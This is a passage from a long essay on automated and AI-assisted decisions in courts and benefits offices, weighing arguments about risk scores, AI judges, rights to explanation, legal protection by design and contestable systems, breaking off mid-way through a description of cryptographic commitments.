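Courts that adopted risk scores have generally left the decision with the judge, and the benefits have been harder to find. Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, she and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges responded to risk scores in sentencing, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was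 that judges remained lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk.

In the Virginia study, some of what looked like poor prediction by judges was the pursuit of a different legal aim. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. An outcome theorist could conclude from the study that courts should stop letting judges override the score, but nobody can rank two decision-makers by their results without first settling which results the law is meant to achieve. This is a difficulty for the whole approach.

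### Freedom from officials' discretion

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) makes a case that depends much less on accuracy. It draws on neo-republicanism, a political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination. Philip Pettit, its leading theorist, holds that one person dominates another if he has an uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally in her choices. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the lack of interference depends on the master remaining kind.

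The rule of law reduces domination by limiting what officials may do, but someone must still interpret and apply the rules. Police officers in the United States may search people on "reasonable suspicion", and because the phrase is vague, courts often defer to the officer's reading of it. Pettit regards such discretion as harmless under certain conditions, including that citizens can contest the decision and have good reason to trust the official. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone the police have searched without consent will disagree.

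Sparks and Jayaram propose that automated systems apply the rules. They argue that a claimant cannot be subject to the will of a system that has none, and that she need not flatter it or worry about its mood. They make a similar argument about equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny observes that inherited laws do not make the living inferior to anyone, since nobody has a continuing social relationship with dead legislators. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of machines.

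One objection to automating decisions is that the system transmits the will of whoever built it. Some defenders of automation reply that a general decision made in advance is still better than an official's choice in each case. For automation to reduce domination, they say, the people's representatives or their delegates must adopt the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's private loan algorithm would fail this test, in their view, because it only encodes the bankers' interests.

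The benefits office's score would also have trouble meeting these conditions. No representative approved the weight it gives to a change of address, and the claimant can hardly contest a calculation that nobody can follow. It is unclear whether everyone could accept a factor whose relevance nobody can explain. Sparks and Jayaram do not limit their argument to any technology, but it supports a published formula applied by computer far better than it supports a black-box model.

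### Language models and judges

Posner and Saran (2025) compared judges and a machine more directly in *Judge AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The test was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and students who had taken the same test resembled the model. Instructions designed to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge did not work.

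GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a single simulated case is weak evidence about judging in general. The more interesting problem is how to score the result. A Washington Post article, which appears on the University of Chicago Law School's website as *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' susceptibility to legally irrelevant facts shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. Volokh would have a panel of experts assess the opinions. But a panel of federal judges might favour the human decisions and a panel of law students the machine's, and the test would then mainly measure the panel's existing views about what judging is for. Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support judges rather than reproduce everything they do.

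In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested support of that kind in a much larger experiment with Pakistan's judiciary, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in its use. The second received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law instead of that training, and the third received only the general course.

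Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 1,848 a year, or 6.3 per cent, at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of the quality of written judgments held steady or improved a little. The researchers estimate savings of about $38.50 for every dollar spent, and at least $10 on conservative assumptions.

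These findings support Susskind's hope that AI can shorten queues. They lend less support to Volokh's argument, because the judges still decided every case and mostly used the tool to clarify legal concepts and improve drafts. A stable appeal rate is also only rough evidence of correctness, since people who cannot afford to challenge a wrong decision may accept it.

### Are machines held to a higher standard than judges?

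Defenders of automation often complain of a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more transparency from machines than human decision-makers achieve. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe the brain as a complex neural network and say that government already runs on human algorithms that are arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones. They think officials should ask case by case which kind would work better, without expecting either to be perfect.

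Volokh applies the point to the reasons judges give. People often cannot be sure why they reached a judgment, especially about whether to believe a witness. They react, then offer explanations they hope will persuade. Sunstein reports research that gives this some support. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that a defendant's mugshot helps predict whether a judge will jail him, even after they controlled for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces, though probably few gave this as a reason.

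Tasioulas replies that human judges can at least possibly make decisions that they can explain and answer for, so it is reasonable to hope for such decisions. He adds that a shared human nature helps people to interpret one another. The first point does little for someone whose own judge was prejudiced against his looks. The second is more useful, because a lawyer who knows how people come to distrust a witness can at least guess what went wrong and argue against it.

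Still, the charge shows only that the reasons people give are less reliable than courts pretend. That might be as good a reason to scrutinize judges more closely as to be less strict about machines. It does refute one easy argument against automation, which compares a real model with an ideal judge who always knows and states her true reasons.

### Where Tasioulas's replies succeed

Tasioulas first answers the outcome theorists by their own standard, the quality of results. When he wrote, no AI system had passed anything like Volokh's test, and he agreed that hopes for automated judging were wishful thinking without strong evidence, such as a randomised trial. The systems have since improved. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says current models can do high-quality legal work but can also make confident and consequential errors.

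A good record is hard to interpret when serious errors are rare. A program that makes a grave mistake in one case out of twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten test cases without making one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a court would need about 300 test cases without a grave mistake, and that confidence would apply only to future cases of the same sort. Volokh's figure of ten tasks is an illustration, and he could ask for more.

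More tests would not help if the future cases were different. Suppose a caseworker and a model have identical records of deciding who qualifies for housing support, but the caseworker was complying with the legal savings limit and the model had only learned to match past decisions. If the legislature lowers the limit, the caseworker reads the amendment and applies the new limit the next morning, while the model continues to match the old decisions.

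Tasioulas's example is Lex Machina, which apparently predicts success in US patent litigation better than patent lawyers do. It uses data about past cases, such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. Such a system might match the courts' decisions most of the time without applying any patent law. If its predictions decided cases, litigants would have an incentive to hire whichever firms it favoured, and a firm's name would no longer indicate a strong case.

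Tasioulas seems most successful here, because his point should trouble even someone who cares only about results. He says that when officials reach a decision because the law requires it, the decision's agreement with the law is more than a coincidence. Knowing that a system reaches its decisions because the law requires them gives people a reason to expect sound decisions in untested cases. Volokh can answer that courts should retest the system whenever the law or the cases change. That would often work for an amended statute, because courts would know when the law changed, but it would work less well for a new kind of tenancy or fraud that nobody has yet noticed. Tasioulas also warns that lawyers who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to scrutinise the machine, and Volokh's panel depends on that skill.

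Tasioulas's second reply would apply even to a system that was always right. People can care about how a decision comes about as well as what it is. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to make her own choice, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. In law, he argues, a judge can commit herself to a decision and answer for it to the person it affects. The designers of an automated system also bear responsibility, but their responsibility to the people it affects is diffuse, and none of them decided any one person's case.

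The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with criminal offenders, says that they prefer a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. But *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary survey findings in which people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, and many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it. A US appeals court showed some concern about AI in February 2026, when it commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in a case about Texas election law. The court quoted a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

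Sparks and Jayaram favour automation but share part of the worry. Citizens can blame and resent an official who treats them badly, and the official can feel it. Sparks and Jayaram think this may be a necessary part of a democratic relationship. People can criticise a machine but can't sensibly resent it, which they compare to the frustration of dealing with a bureaucrat who had no choice but to follow the rules. They remark that society isn't like a marriage, and are unsure how much the difference matters.

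Tasioulas would weigh answerability against accuracy one use at a time, and he does not claim that answerability always matters more. For a parking fine, a quick and correct decision probably satisfies nearly everyone. A person facing prison has a much stronger claim to a judge who will take responsibility for the sentence. The frozen housing payment falls somewhere in between. Whether or not the claimant would prefer to deal with a person, she needs reasons she can respond to in order to find out whether the office has made a mistake, because a correct result alone would not show her that it was correct.

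## The view that opaque prediction fails to treat people as agents

Some critics think the benefits office can wrong the claimant even when its score for her is accurate. In their view, a state that governs people by predicting them stops treating them as agents.

The claimant might have three complaints: the office judged her by what other people did, nobody will tell her why it chose her, and nothing she says can change the decision. Critics often treat these as one complaint, but an office could address one without addressing the others. If it published a points table, she could see why it chose her, but it would still be judging her by other people's records. An official with the power to lift the freeze could listen to her even if neither of them understood the score. Making the model transparent would therefore answer some complaints better than others.

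### Micro-directives and private agency

Endicott and Yeung's *The Death of Law?* (2021) considers "micro-directives", a use of data that goes well beyond a risk score. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that these will replace general rules. Each is a command computed for one person in one situation, perhaps from her online behaviour. Endicott and Yeung imagine the commands arriving on a "legal satnav", a phone app that would tell each of us what the law required at that moment.

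Drink-driving shows the attraction of assessing people individually. A law against driving while "unduly dangerous" would fit its purpose perfectly, but drivers would depend on a police officer's opinion of them. A fixed blood-alcohol limit gives the officer something to measure, but it stops some people who could drive safely and allows others who can't. A system that assessed each person's actual driving could avoid both problems. Endicott and Yeung do not object in principle to such a system, or to computerised driving tests and traffic lights that learn from the flow of cars.

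Endicott and Yeung do object when a computation replaces something that a person ought to do for herself. Their main example is a proposal by Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz for people who die without a will. The state would ask volunteers how they wanted to leave their property, then infer a dead person's wishes from the volunteers whose data resembled hers. Endicott and Yeung oppose abolishing wills, but they point out that the same reasoning would support it, since a will can go out of date and a program could follow someone's preferences from day to day.

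1. The state ought to leave people responsible for certain central parts of their lives, including their property and whom they marry.
2. People are responsible for an arrangement only if they brought it about by their own act.
3. An arrangement that a computer infers from someone's data is not her act, however well it matches what she wants.
4. In those parts of life, therefore, the state should not put a computation in place of her act.

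They call this requirement the principle of private agency. If a machine sent your uncle a present because your data showed that you were fond of him, he might be pleased, but you would have done nothing to earn his thanks. It would be worse if a machine registered two people as married because it predicted they would be happy. A dating site may still suggest a partner and a program may still draft a will, because the person decides whether to accept.

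The second premise is convincing about presents and marriages, but it is less clear that it rules out what Porat and Strahilevitz actually proposed. Someone who dies without a will did not choose the result of the present default rules either, and under the proposal she could still have made a will. Endicott and Yeung answer that the default rules have other purposes, such as providing for children and keeping a family housed. They may well be right, but their answer is about the purpose of inheritance law, and a believer in private agency could accept or reject it.

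They also credit Joseph Raz with observing that personalised rules can make people freer. If lawmakers forbid something to everyone because they cannot tell who would do it dangerously, a rule restricting only those who would could leave everyone else free to do it.

The principle gives the benefits claimant only limited help. The law gives her the power to make a will, but it has never let claimants decide whether the office investigates them. Her case depends more on how the state must act.

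### Public agency and the machine tribunal

The principle of public agency requires the community to act through officials and institutions that can show the reasons for what they do. Endicott and Yeung illustrate this principle with a tribunal that has too many cases. One plan is to pass the simpler ones to a junior tribunal of newly qualified solicitors. The other is to train a program on the tribunal's past decisions and make its predictions binding. The cases might concern whether an Uber driver is an employee or a contractor. The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie has claimed that machine learning can predict how a Canadian court would answer that question with more than 98 per cent confidence. Endicott and Yeung say they are not sure what this figure means, but they suppose for the sake of argument that the program is always right.

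They would still choose the solicitors, even though the solicitors might sometimes be wrong. Adjudicating means hearing the parties' arguments and weighing them against the law. The program only predicts what somebody who did that would conclude. If its predictions bind the parties, nobody has adjudicated, and nobody can be responsible for the judgment. They add that a right to appeal to people might make the arrangement acceptable.

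This argument does not depend on opacity. Endicott and Yeung list inscrutability among the "collateral" objections to such systems, and think a technical account of how a network produced its output describes a mechanism without giving a reason. A ten-feature logistic regression that predicted the tribunal's decisions would fail in the same way, even though the parties could check its arithmetic.

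People can, however, take responsibility for a formula in advance. A legislature that debates a points table and enacts it has acted on reasons, even if a computer then adds up the points. The argument seems to allow this, since such a table is a general rule. A learned score is different because nobody chose the weights. Legislators could still go through the ten weights of a regression and adopt only those they were prepared to defend, but they could not do this with ten million weights. So opacity does matter to public agency, but only because it prevents anyone from adopting the rule for reasons.

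Endicott and Yeung describe a program that compares a new case with old ones, but a language model can take in each side's argument and write a reply to it. They would presumably still call the result a simulation, because they say that even output indistinguishable from a human tribunal's would not be a judgment. Their case would then rest almost entirely on responsibility, and Volokh would want to know what a litigant loses if the reply is good but no one is responsible for it.

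Endicott and Yeung apply both principles only "in certain crucial respects", and they say a complete list of these may be impossible. Their reasoning about traffic lights helps somewhat, since the community doesn't need a reasoned decision about which lane gets a green light at a given moment. Perhaps it doesn't need one about whose file a clerk rereads either, but it surely needs one before it freezes a payment.

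### The incomputable self

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) worries about how profiles affect people's sense of who they are. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead between the "me" that others can describe and the "I" that responds to the description. The office's file describes a "me" who is female, is 34 and has moved twice. The claimant can laugh at this description, resent it or set out to prove it wrong, but the file does not contain the "I" that responds in these ways. On Hildebrandt's account, a self develops through such exchanges and is never finished. She connects this with Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new, and with the fact that nobody can train a model on data from the future.

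She concludes that people are incomputable, in the sense that computers can process data about a person in several ways, but none of them settles who that person is. If an institution treats one profile as definitive and arranges people's choices around it, they adapt to those choices and have less room to become anything else. Hildebrandt therefore wants companies and governments to explore rival ways of describing the same person or event. She calls this practice "agonistic machine learning" and has developed it into proposals for designing machine-learning systems.

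The claim about rival descriptions is well supported, since equally accurate models can produce different results for the same household. A family that a model classifies as frequent movers might also be one whose landlords keep selling the homes it rents.

It is harder to say what the deeper claim about the self adds. The office claims only that the claimant's file resembles files in which investigators found overpayments, not that it knows who she is. A dental surgery can predict which patients will miss appointments without threatening anybody's identity, and a caseworker's notes describe a claimant from the outside just as a model does. Hildebrandt's worry has more force when the same profile affects the jobs a person hears about, the credit she can get and the inspections she faces, and she seldom has a chance to show that it is mistaken. Publishing the profile would not necessarily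 help, because a household publicly labelled "high risk" might find the label harder to escape than a secret one.

### Being judged by what other people did

Geddes illustrates the complaint about group statistics with a story about a concert. Ninety-nine per cent of the audience got in without paying. You bought a ticket, but the state prosecutes you because any given member of the audience probably didn't. If 1,000 people were there, a prosecutor who charged them all would be right about 990 of them and would convict the ten who had paid. Geddes argues that those ten people's choice to buy a ticket then has no effect on whether they are punished, and that people have little incentive to obey the law if the state will punish them for what others do. Everyone in the courtroom could follow the prosecutor's reasoning, so transparency would not solve the problem.

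One could object that all evidence is partly statistical. In another of Geddes's examples, a ride-hailing car hits a pedestrian. Either a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says it was an Uber, or there is no witness and 80 per cent of such cars in the area are Ubers. Most people would more readily hold Uber liable in the first case, though the probability is the same and the witness's reliability is itself a statistic. Geddes answers that if Uber must pay whenever nobody saw the car, its rival Lyft has little incentive to drive more safely.

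This is a good reason not to impose liability on market share alone, but a weaker reason not to investigate. Police who began by checking Uber's trip records would hardly wrong the company, and an office that only reread a claimant's file would hardly wrong her.

General rules also treat people as members of classes. A thoughtful 17-year-old cannot vote where the voting age is 18, although many less thoughtful adults can. Endicott and Yeung accept that general rules are somewhat arbitrary, but they oppose replacing the voting age with a computed test of each person's maturity. By setting a single age, they argue, a community expresses its refusal to rank its members' judgment when it gives them political power. This is a persuasive defence of the voting age, but it gives little support to a rule whose whole purpose is to sort claimants.

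The claimant therefore cannot object merely that the office classified her, but she has a better case against some of the features it used. A speed limit classifies drivers as speeders only if they speed, and a claimant can usually avoid a mismatch between her declared income and the tax record. But her age and her divorce are not wrongs she could have avoided. A score that counted them would be open to this complaint even if it were fully readable, and an unreadable score that drew only on her own dealings with the office would be less open to it.

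Geddes does not ask courts to give up prediction, and warns against nostalgia for the older picture of a self-determining individual, because crime has social causes that no single person controls. This limit on the argument seems sensible, since courts that looked closely at each defendant's intentions have also done much injustice.

### Being unable to learn the reason

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* describes how teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him. She argues for a right to explanation in roughly these steps.

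1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning their lives under them and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them must protect this interest if they are to be fair and legitimate.
3. People usually cannot advocate for themselves in this way without explanations.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
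5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Vredenburgh's evidence for the third step includes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs around 2012 and was rejected for every one. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because Behm had bipolar disorder, and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and with the same information they would not have known there was anything to complain about. She therefore thinks applicants need to know why an employer considers a test relevant, as well as how they did on it.

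She asks for the rule, the main reasons for it, and an account of what people generally have to do to get the result they want, rather than a record of everything that went into one decision. This demand applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, so her complaint about opacity also covers an office whose staff cannot say what its rules are for. A readable table would meet only part of the demand if nobody knew why the facts in it should count.

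The fourth step is the most doubtful. Vredenburgh recognises that an explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what mattered, that an accurate one may require an expert, and that tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much. She proposes that the institution, or experts who charge nothing, give general descriptions of the rules. If a model is too complex to describe, the description can be drawn from a simpler model that imitates it.

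That reply works better for bureaucracies than for black-box models. As evidence that the burden is bearable, she points to British guidance on discipline at work, which requires employers to have clear rules and record their reasons. But an employer whose managers can state the rules they decide by can already give most of the explanation. If the benefits office used an imitation that matched its real model for 95 per cent of the 500 households it selects, 25 households would be told a rule that had not selected them. The planning advice could also mislead, for instance if claimants were advised to report every change in earnings when frequent reports counted against them in the real model.

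*No right to an explanation* goes further and denies that people have such a right in most cases, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. This is plausible for minor decisions, since an office that carefully explained every parking permit decision would have less to spend on things that applicants probably want more. It is less plausible when housing payments are frozen, because the claimant may lose her home before she finds out what to dispute. Vredenburgh's argument seems to support a duty to explain that varies with what a person stands to lose, which is less simple than a general right but easier to defend.

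*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that those who govern by computer owe an explanation to the community as a whole, so that it can judge whether they use their power legitimately and with proper authority. They must show that their training data are suitable evidence, that their process is robust and that it can reach the right decisions for the right reasons. Publishing the weights would not be enough. But an office could meet this duty with a report to parliament and still leave the claimant with no idea why it chose her. One could also object that a government may be legitimate even if ordinary citizens cannot tell that it is. Lazar's case is strongest as an account of what makes power accountable, because citizens cannot check how power is used unless someone shows them.

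In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham connect legitimacy with autonomy, people's capacity to govern their own lives. They draw on John Christman's view that political principles are legitimate only if reasonable citizens "would not be understandably alienated from them", and on Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test. Pettit thinks that under a legitimate government, people disappointed by a decision can put it down to bad luck rather than to someone else's control over them. A claimant the office picked at random for a check could probably put it down to bad luck, but she could not be expected to do so if her score was high because earlier caseworkers distrusted people from her estate.

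If the score is opaque, she cannot tell which of these happened. The score could still be legitimate, since a rule could deserve her acceptance without her knowing what it was. But Rubel and colleagues also accept the philosopher Fabienne Peter's view that legitimacy must involve the attitudes of at least some citizens. On that view, someone outside the office would have to know enough about the score to accept or reject it, even if the claimant did not.

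### Being unable to answer

A person can know exactly why an office decided against her and still have little chance of getting the decision corrected. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) discusses a 2006 plan in Indiana to automate eligibility checks for welfare programmes, including food stamps. The system treated small departures from the application process, such as missing a caseworker's phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, and denied the benefit. An applicant might understand this rule perfectly, but explaining why she missed the call did her little good because caseworkers had too little freedom to correct the mistake.

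In Idaho, by contrast, people needed to see inside the system first. The state used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults, and cut many of them. When those affected went to court, they learned that the formula took $8,095 off a person's budget for having an additional neurological impairment, and $5,715 for needing a high level of help with eating. Seeing these figures gave the claimants a strong argument, because anyone can tell without expert training that the deductions are backwards.

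Smuha (2026) uses such cases in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* to describe a slide from the rule of law to "rule by law", in which governments keep the forms of law but lose sight of its purpose of protecting people. She sets out five pathologies of "algorithmic rule by law". Governments put efficiency ahead of rights and administrative justice, which she calls the primacy of techno-rationality. Influence passes from trained civil servants to the few people who design the software, creating a "rule of coders". Software automates legalism by applying rules rigidly, without the discretion that softens them in hard cases. Accountability suffers because parliaments and courts cannot see what the executive is doing. Finally, the legal system becomes systemically vulnerable because whoever controls the infrastructure can change how the law applies to everyone, almost instantly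 and perhaps without anyone noticing.

Only the loss of accountability depends directly on opacity, though secrecy also makes the infrastructure easier to abuse. A government could cause the other three problems with a published spreadsheet. Programmers who turn "exceptional circumstances" in Belgian migration law into a checklist must decide in advance which circumstances count, so an applicant whose misfortune nobody foresaw will fail however clear and public the list is. A learned model might even handle unusual combinations of facts better than a rigid list.

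Smuha says she is describing a worst case, which can come about through negligence, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or by design. She chose her examples because they showed a risk to the rule of law. They establish that democracies can fail in these ways, but not how often they do.

### Whether better results serve agency

A defender of the score can argue that using it is better for people's agency. Suppose the office investigates 500 households a year either way, and finds 150 overpayments when caseworkers choose the households and 250 when the model does. Using the model would then cut the number of investigated households that owed nothing from 350 to 250. A hundred more households would keep their rent money, and people can plan their lives much better when they are not fighting to stay in their homes.

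Endicott and Yeung reply to a similar argument by saying that the law does not exist to satisfy preferences. That is a good answer to someone who wants a machine to choose people's spouses, but a poor one here, because the hundred households gain something that agency requires, and a critic who cares about agency has to count that gain. If the office could choose only between these two methods, the case for the model would be strong.

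Offices seldom face only that choice. They can use the model to decide which files to read, and continue payments until someone has read them. Even with the model's better record, the 250 households that owe nothing and get a letter anyway would still need to know what the office suspects and be able to tell someone that it is wrong.

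## The view that systems should be built to be contested

The claimant might find an official willing to listen and still get nowhere, because the office had overwritten the model that selected her or given its staff no power to lift the freeze. Hildebrandt wants the people who build such systems to prevent this. Under her proposal, legal protection by design, they would build rights and checks on power into the technology and keep its decisions open to challenge.

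### Rules that nobody can disobey

In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt contrasts her proposal with "legal by design", in which engineers translate a legal rule into software so that compliance becomes automatic. One example is a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement without either party having to act. Another would be software that stops payments to any claimant whose bank balance exceeds the savings limit.

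Suppose the claimant is holding some money for her sister, and the regulations do not say whether it counts as her savings. Under a written rule, she can decide that it does not, go on claiming, and defend her reading before a tribunal at the risk of losing. The software applies the reading built into it as soon as the money arrives. Making, interpreting and enforcing the rule happen in one step, so she has no opportunity to argue. Hildebrandt, following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, concludes that a rule nobody can disobey is "discipline or administration" rather than law. She therefore calls "legal by design" an oxymoron.

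Disobeying a rule and disputing it are different things, however, and the second seems to matter more. An employer who deducts income tax from wages gives employees no chance to disobey, but they can dispute the amount and get a refund, and few people would say that tax law had stopped being law for them. The chance to disobey still has some practical value. If the software stops the claimant's payments first, she has to argue her case while she falls behind with the rent. (AI agents trained never to break the law raise the same difficulty.)

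A risk score does not force anyone to do anything, but Hildebrandt objects that prediction anticipates a legal outcome without offering arguments for it. In her view, written law protects people partly because text is ambiguous and open to rival readings. Nobody can assume that software or statistics will protect them in the same way, so someone has to design an equivalent. In *Legal by Design?*, Hildebrandt (2021) suggests asking which problems a legal technology solves, leaves unsolved and creates. The score solves the office's problem of whom to investigate, but it leaves the claimant's problem of how to answer unsolved, and it creates a new problem if staff stop forming their own view of the file.

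### Why not ethics by design?

Many companies and public bodies promise to build values such as fairness and transparency into their systems, an approach known as ethics by design. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, thinks it can help developers notice problems but cannot protect anyone's rights by itself. Ethical theories conflict, their link to legal rights is often loose, and people who break an ethical guideline rarely face consequences. He adds that ethics has no settled procedure for weighing one value against another and lacks closure, meaning that no authority can end a dispute.

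He applies this to an imaginary system, based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, that decides who is eligible for benefits. Under ethics by design, the agency might test for discrimination, train its caseworkers and set up a review board. But if faster decisions meant treating some group less fairly, the agency would settle the conflict internally, and a family that lost out could do little but complain. Legal protection by design would require records and procedures that let the family take the dispute to a regulator or a court.

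Comparing voluntary guidelines as they work in practice with legal duties as they are supposed to work is slightly unfair to ethics. The Dutch tax authority already answered to courts and a data protection regulator. Moraes partly anticipates this objection when he says legal institutions enforce rights and design only makes their work easier. Good records will not save the family's home if a court defers to the agency or takes four years to hear the case.

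### What the office would have to build

Hildebrandt's first requirement is that people can test the system, because they cannot contest an output they cannot check. She suggests a duty to use open-source software. This would not be enough for a learned model, since the source code mostly describes how the office trained it. The claimant's expert would also need the weights, or at least to be able to submit altered files and see how the score changed.

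The office would also have to keep logs detailed enough to use at a hearing, recording which version of the model scored the claimant, what data it used and what the official did next. Systems should run checks by default, such as looking for bias in the training data, even if no one has complained. The benefits office could set its software to continue payments unless a named official entered a legal ground for stopping them.

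Hildebrandt raises the more unusual possibility of training several kinds of algorithm on the same data so that lawyers can see where the predictions differ. This is part of what she means by agonistic machine learning. If two models out of three would not have selected the claimant, her lawyer can use that to challenge the decision, and the official has a reason to reread the file. Agreement would prove less, since the models may share an error.

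Agonistic machine learning also applies to decisions made before training. Hildebrandt wants the people a system will affect to help choose its task, training data and measure of success. She draws on a proposal by Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts that researchers who claim to have confirmed a prediction should publicly register their choices beforehand, including how they will clean the data and judge the results. Researchers should also report several measures of performance, so that they cannot choose only the one that makes the model look best. A claimants' group could use such a register to object that the office counted its own payment errors as overpayments. But the group would have to find out about the project and understand it in time, which is a lot to expect of people who are short of money.

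Hildebrandt also insists that explaining a decision is different from justifying it. A judge cannot justify a ruling by citing her breakfast, even if it influenced her. Similarly, the office would need a legal ground for freezing payments that held up regardless of how the model reached its score. Her view could therefore allow an opaque model to be used to select which files officials read, provided that an official then found a proper ground in the file and the claimant could dispute it. But if officials looked for a ground to fit each high score, the claimant would be disputing a reason that had played no part in selecting her.

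### The AI Act and the cookie banner

Moraes reads the European Union's AI Act as an attempt at legal protection by design. A benefits system like the one he imagines would probably count as high-risk. Its provider would have to manage the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The public authority would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But providers of some systems may assess their own compliance, although regulators can ask to see the documents. Since he wrote, an amending law has delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

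His most familiar example of legal protection by design is the cookie banner, which asks a website's visitors for permission to store tracking files on their devices. European data protection law requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent, and the banner builds the request for consent into the page. It gives visitors a choice and constrains the website, which is supposed to follow their settings. Regulators can still decide whether the choice was genuine.

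Many websites then designed the cookie banner to defeat its purpose, using deceptive patterns that lead visitors to accept more cookies than the site needs and more than they realise. Regulators in France, the United Kingdom and Brazil have had to publish guidance on telling good banners from bad ones. For Moraes, this shows why code cannot guarantee legal protection without outside oversight.

It also exposes a weakness in his own approach, because organisations usually design the safeguards meant to restrain them. A benefits office could comply with a duty to offer an appeal by putting a link at the bottom of the fourth page of a letter. If few people then appealed, the office might cite that as evidence that its decisions were sound.

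Bad design can harm people even when nobody intends to deceive them. Koulu's *Crafting Digital Transparency* describes a Finnish web service for unemployed people claiming benefits. The employment authority had tested it only on laptops, but most jobseekers used phones, which did not show important content. They left required sections blank, and the authority pursued them for repayment. Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official action, held that the authority should have considered how people would actually use the service.

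No learned model was involved. Watching ten jobseekers fill in the form on their phones would have revealed the problem, though inspecting the code for bias probably would not have. Koulu therefore wants lawyers to examine how people make design choices as well as the finished product, and to treat accessibility and usability as legal values that officials can measure.

### Frameworks for contestable AI

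*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) reviews earlier work and identifies five features of a contestable system. These are safeguards against harmful behaviour, some interactive control for people over decisions, explanations of what the system does, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The paper also identifies six practices for developers, including continued checks after release and agonistic approaches to development, which treat disagreement as legitimate and useful.

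The same group then tried the framework out on 17 civil servants in a large European city. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), the group showed them a video it had made about an imagined city service that used camera-equipped vehicles and was open to dispute. The officials worried about who would speak for residents, how challenges would fit with existing democratic procedures, and whether the city had the capacity to handle them. Interviews about an imagined service cannot show whether anyone would win a dispute, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies outside the software.

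In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested how people react to algorithmic decisions about them. They gave 267 participants a loan scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when they could contest the outcome, and explanations made them feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. The study supports giving people a way to appeal, but the loan was hypothetical, and people may react differently when their own money is at stake. An appeal can also seem fair without correcting anything.

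### Proving that one rule decided every case

Most of these proposals open up the system to some extent. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to keep the model secret and still prove that an authority applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everyone, a property the paper calls procedural regularity. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Tax cheats may exploit published code, most people cannot read it, and a person who has seen the rule can still wonder whether the office used it in her case.

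Their method relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. From any digital file, a computer can calculate a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents, along with an opening key that the owner can later use to show that the string belongs to exactly that file. Substituting a different file would take an infeasible amount of computation.

1. Before scoring anyone, the office publishes a commitment A to its rule r, which here is the trained model and the threshold.
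2. When it decides a case, it publishes a commitment B to the claimant's data x and a commitment C to the decision y.
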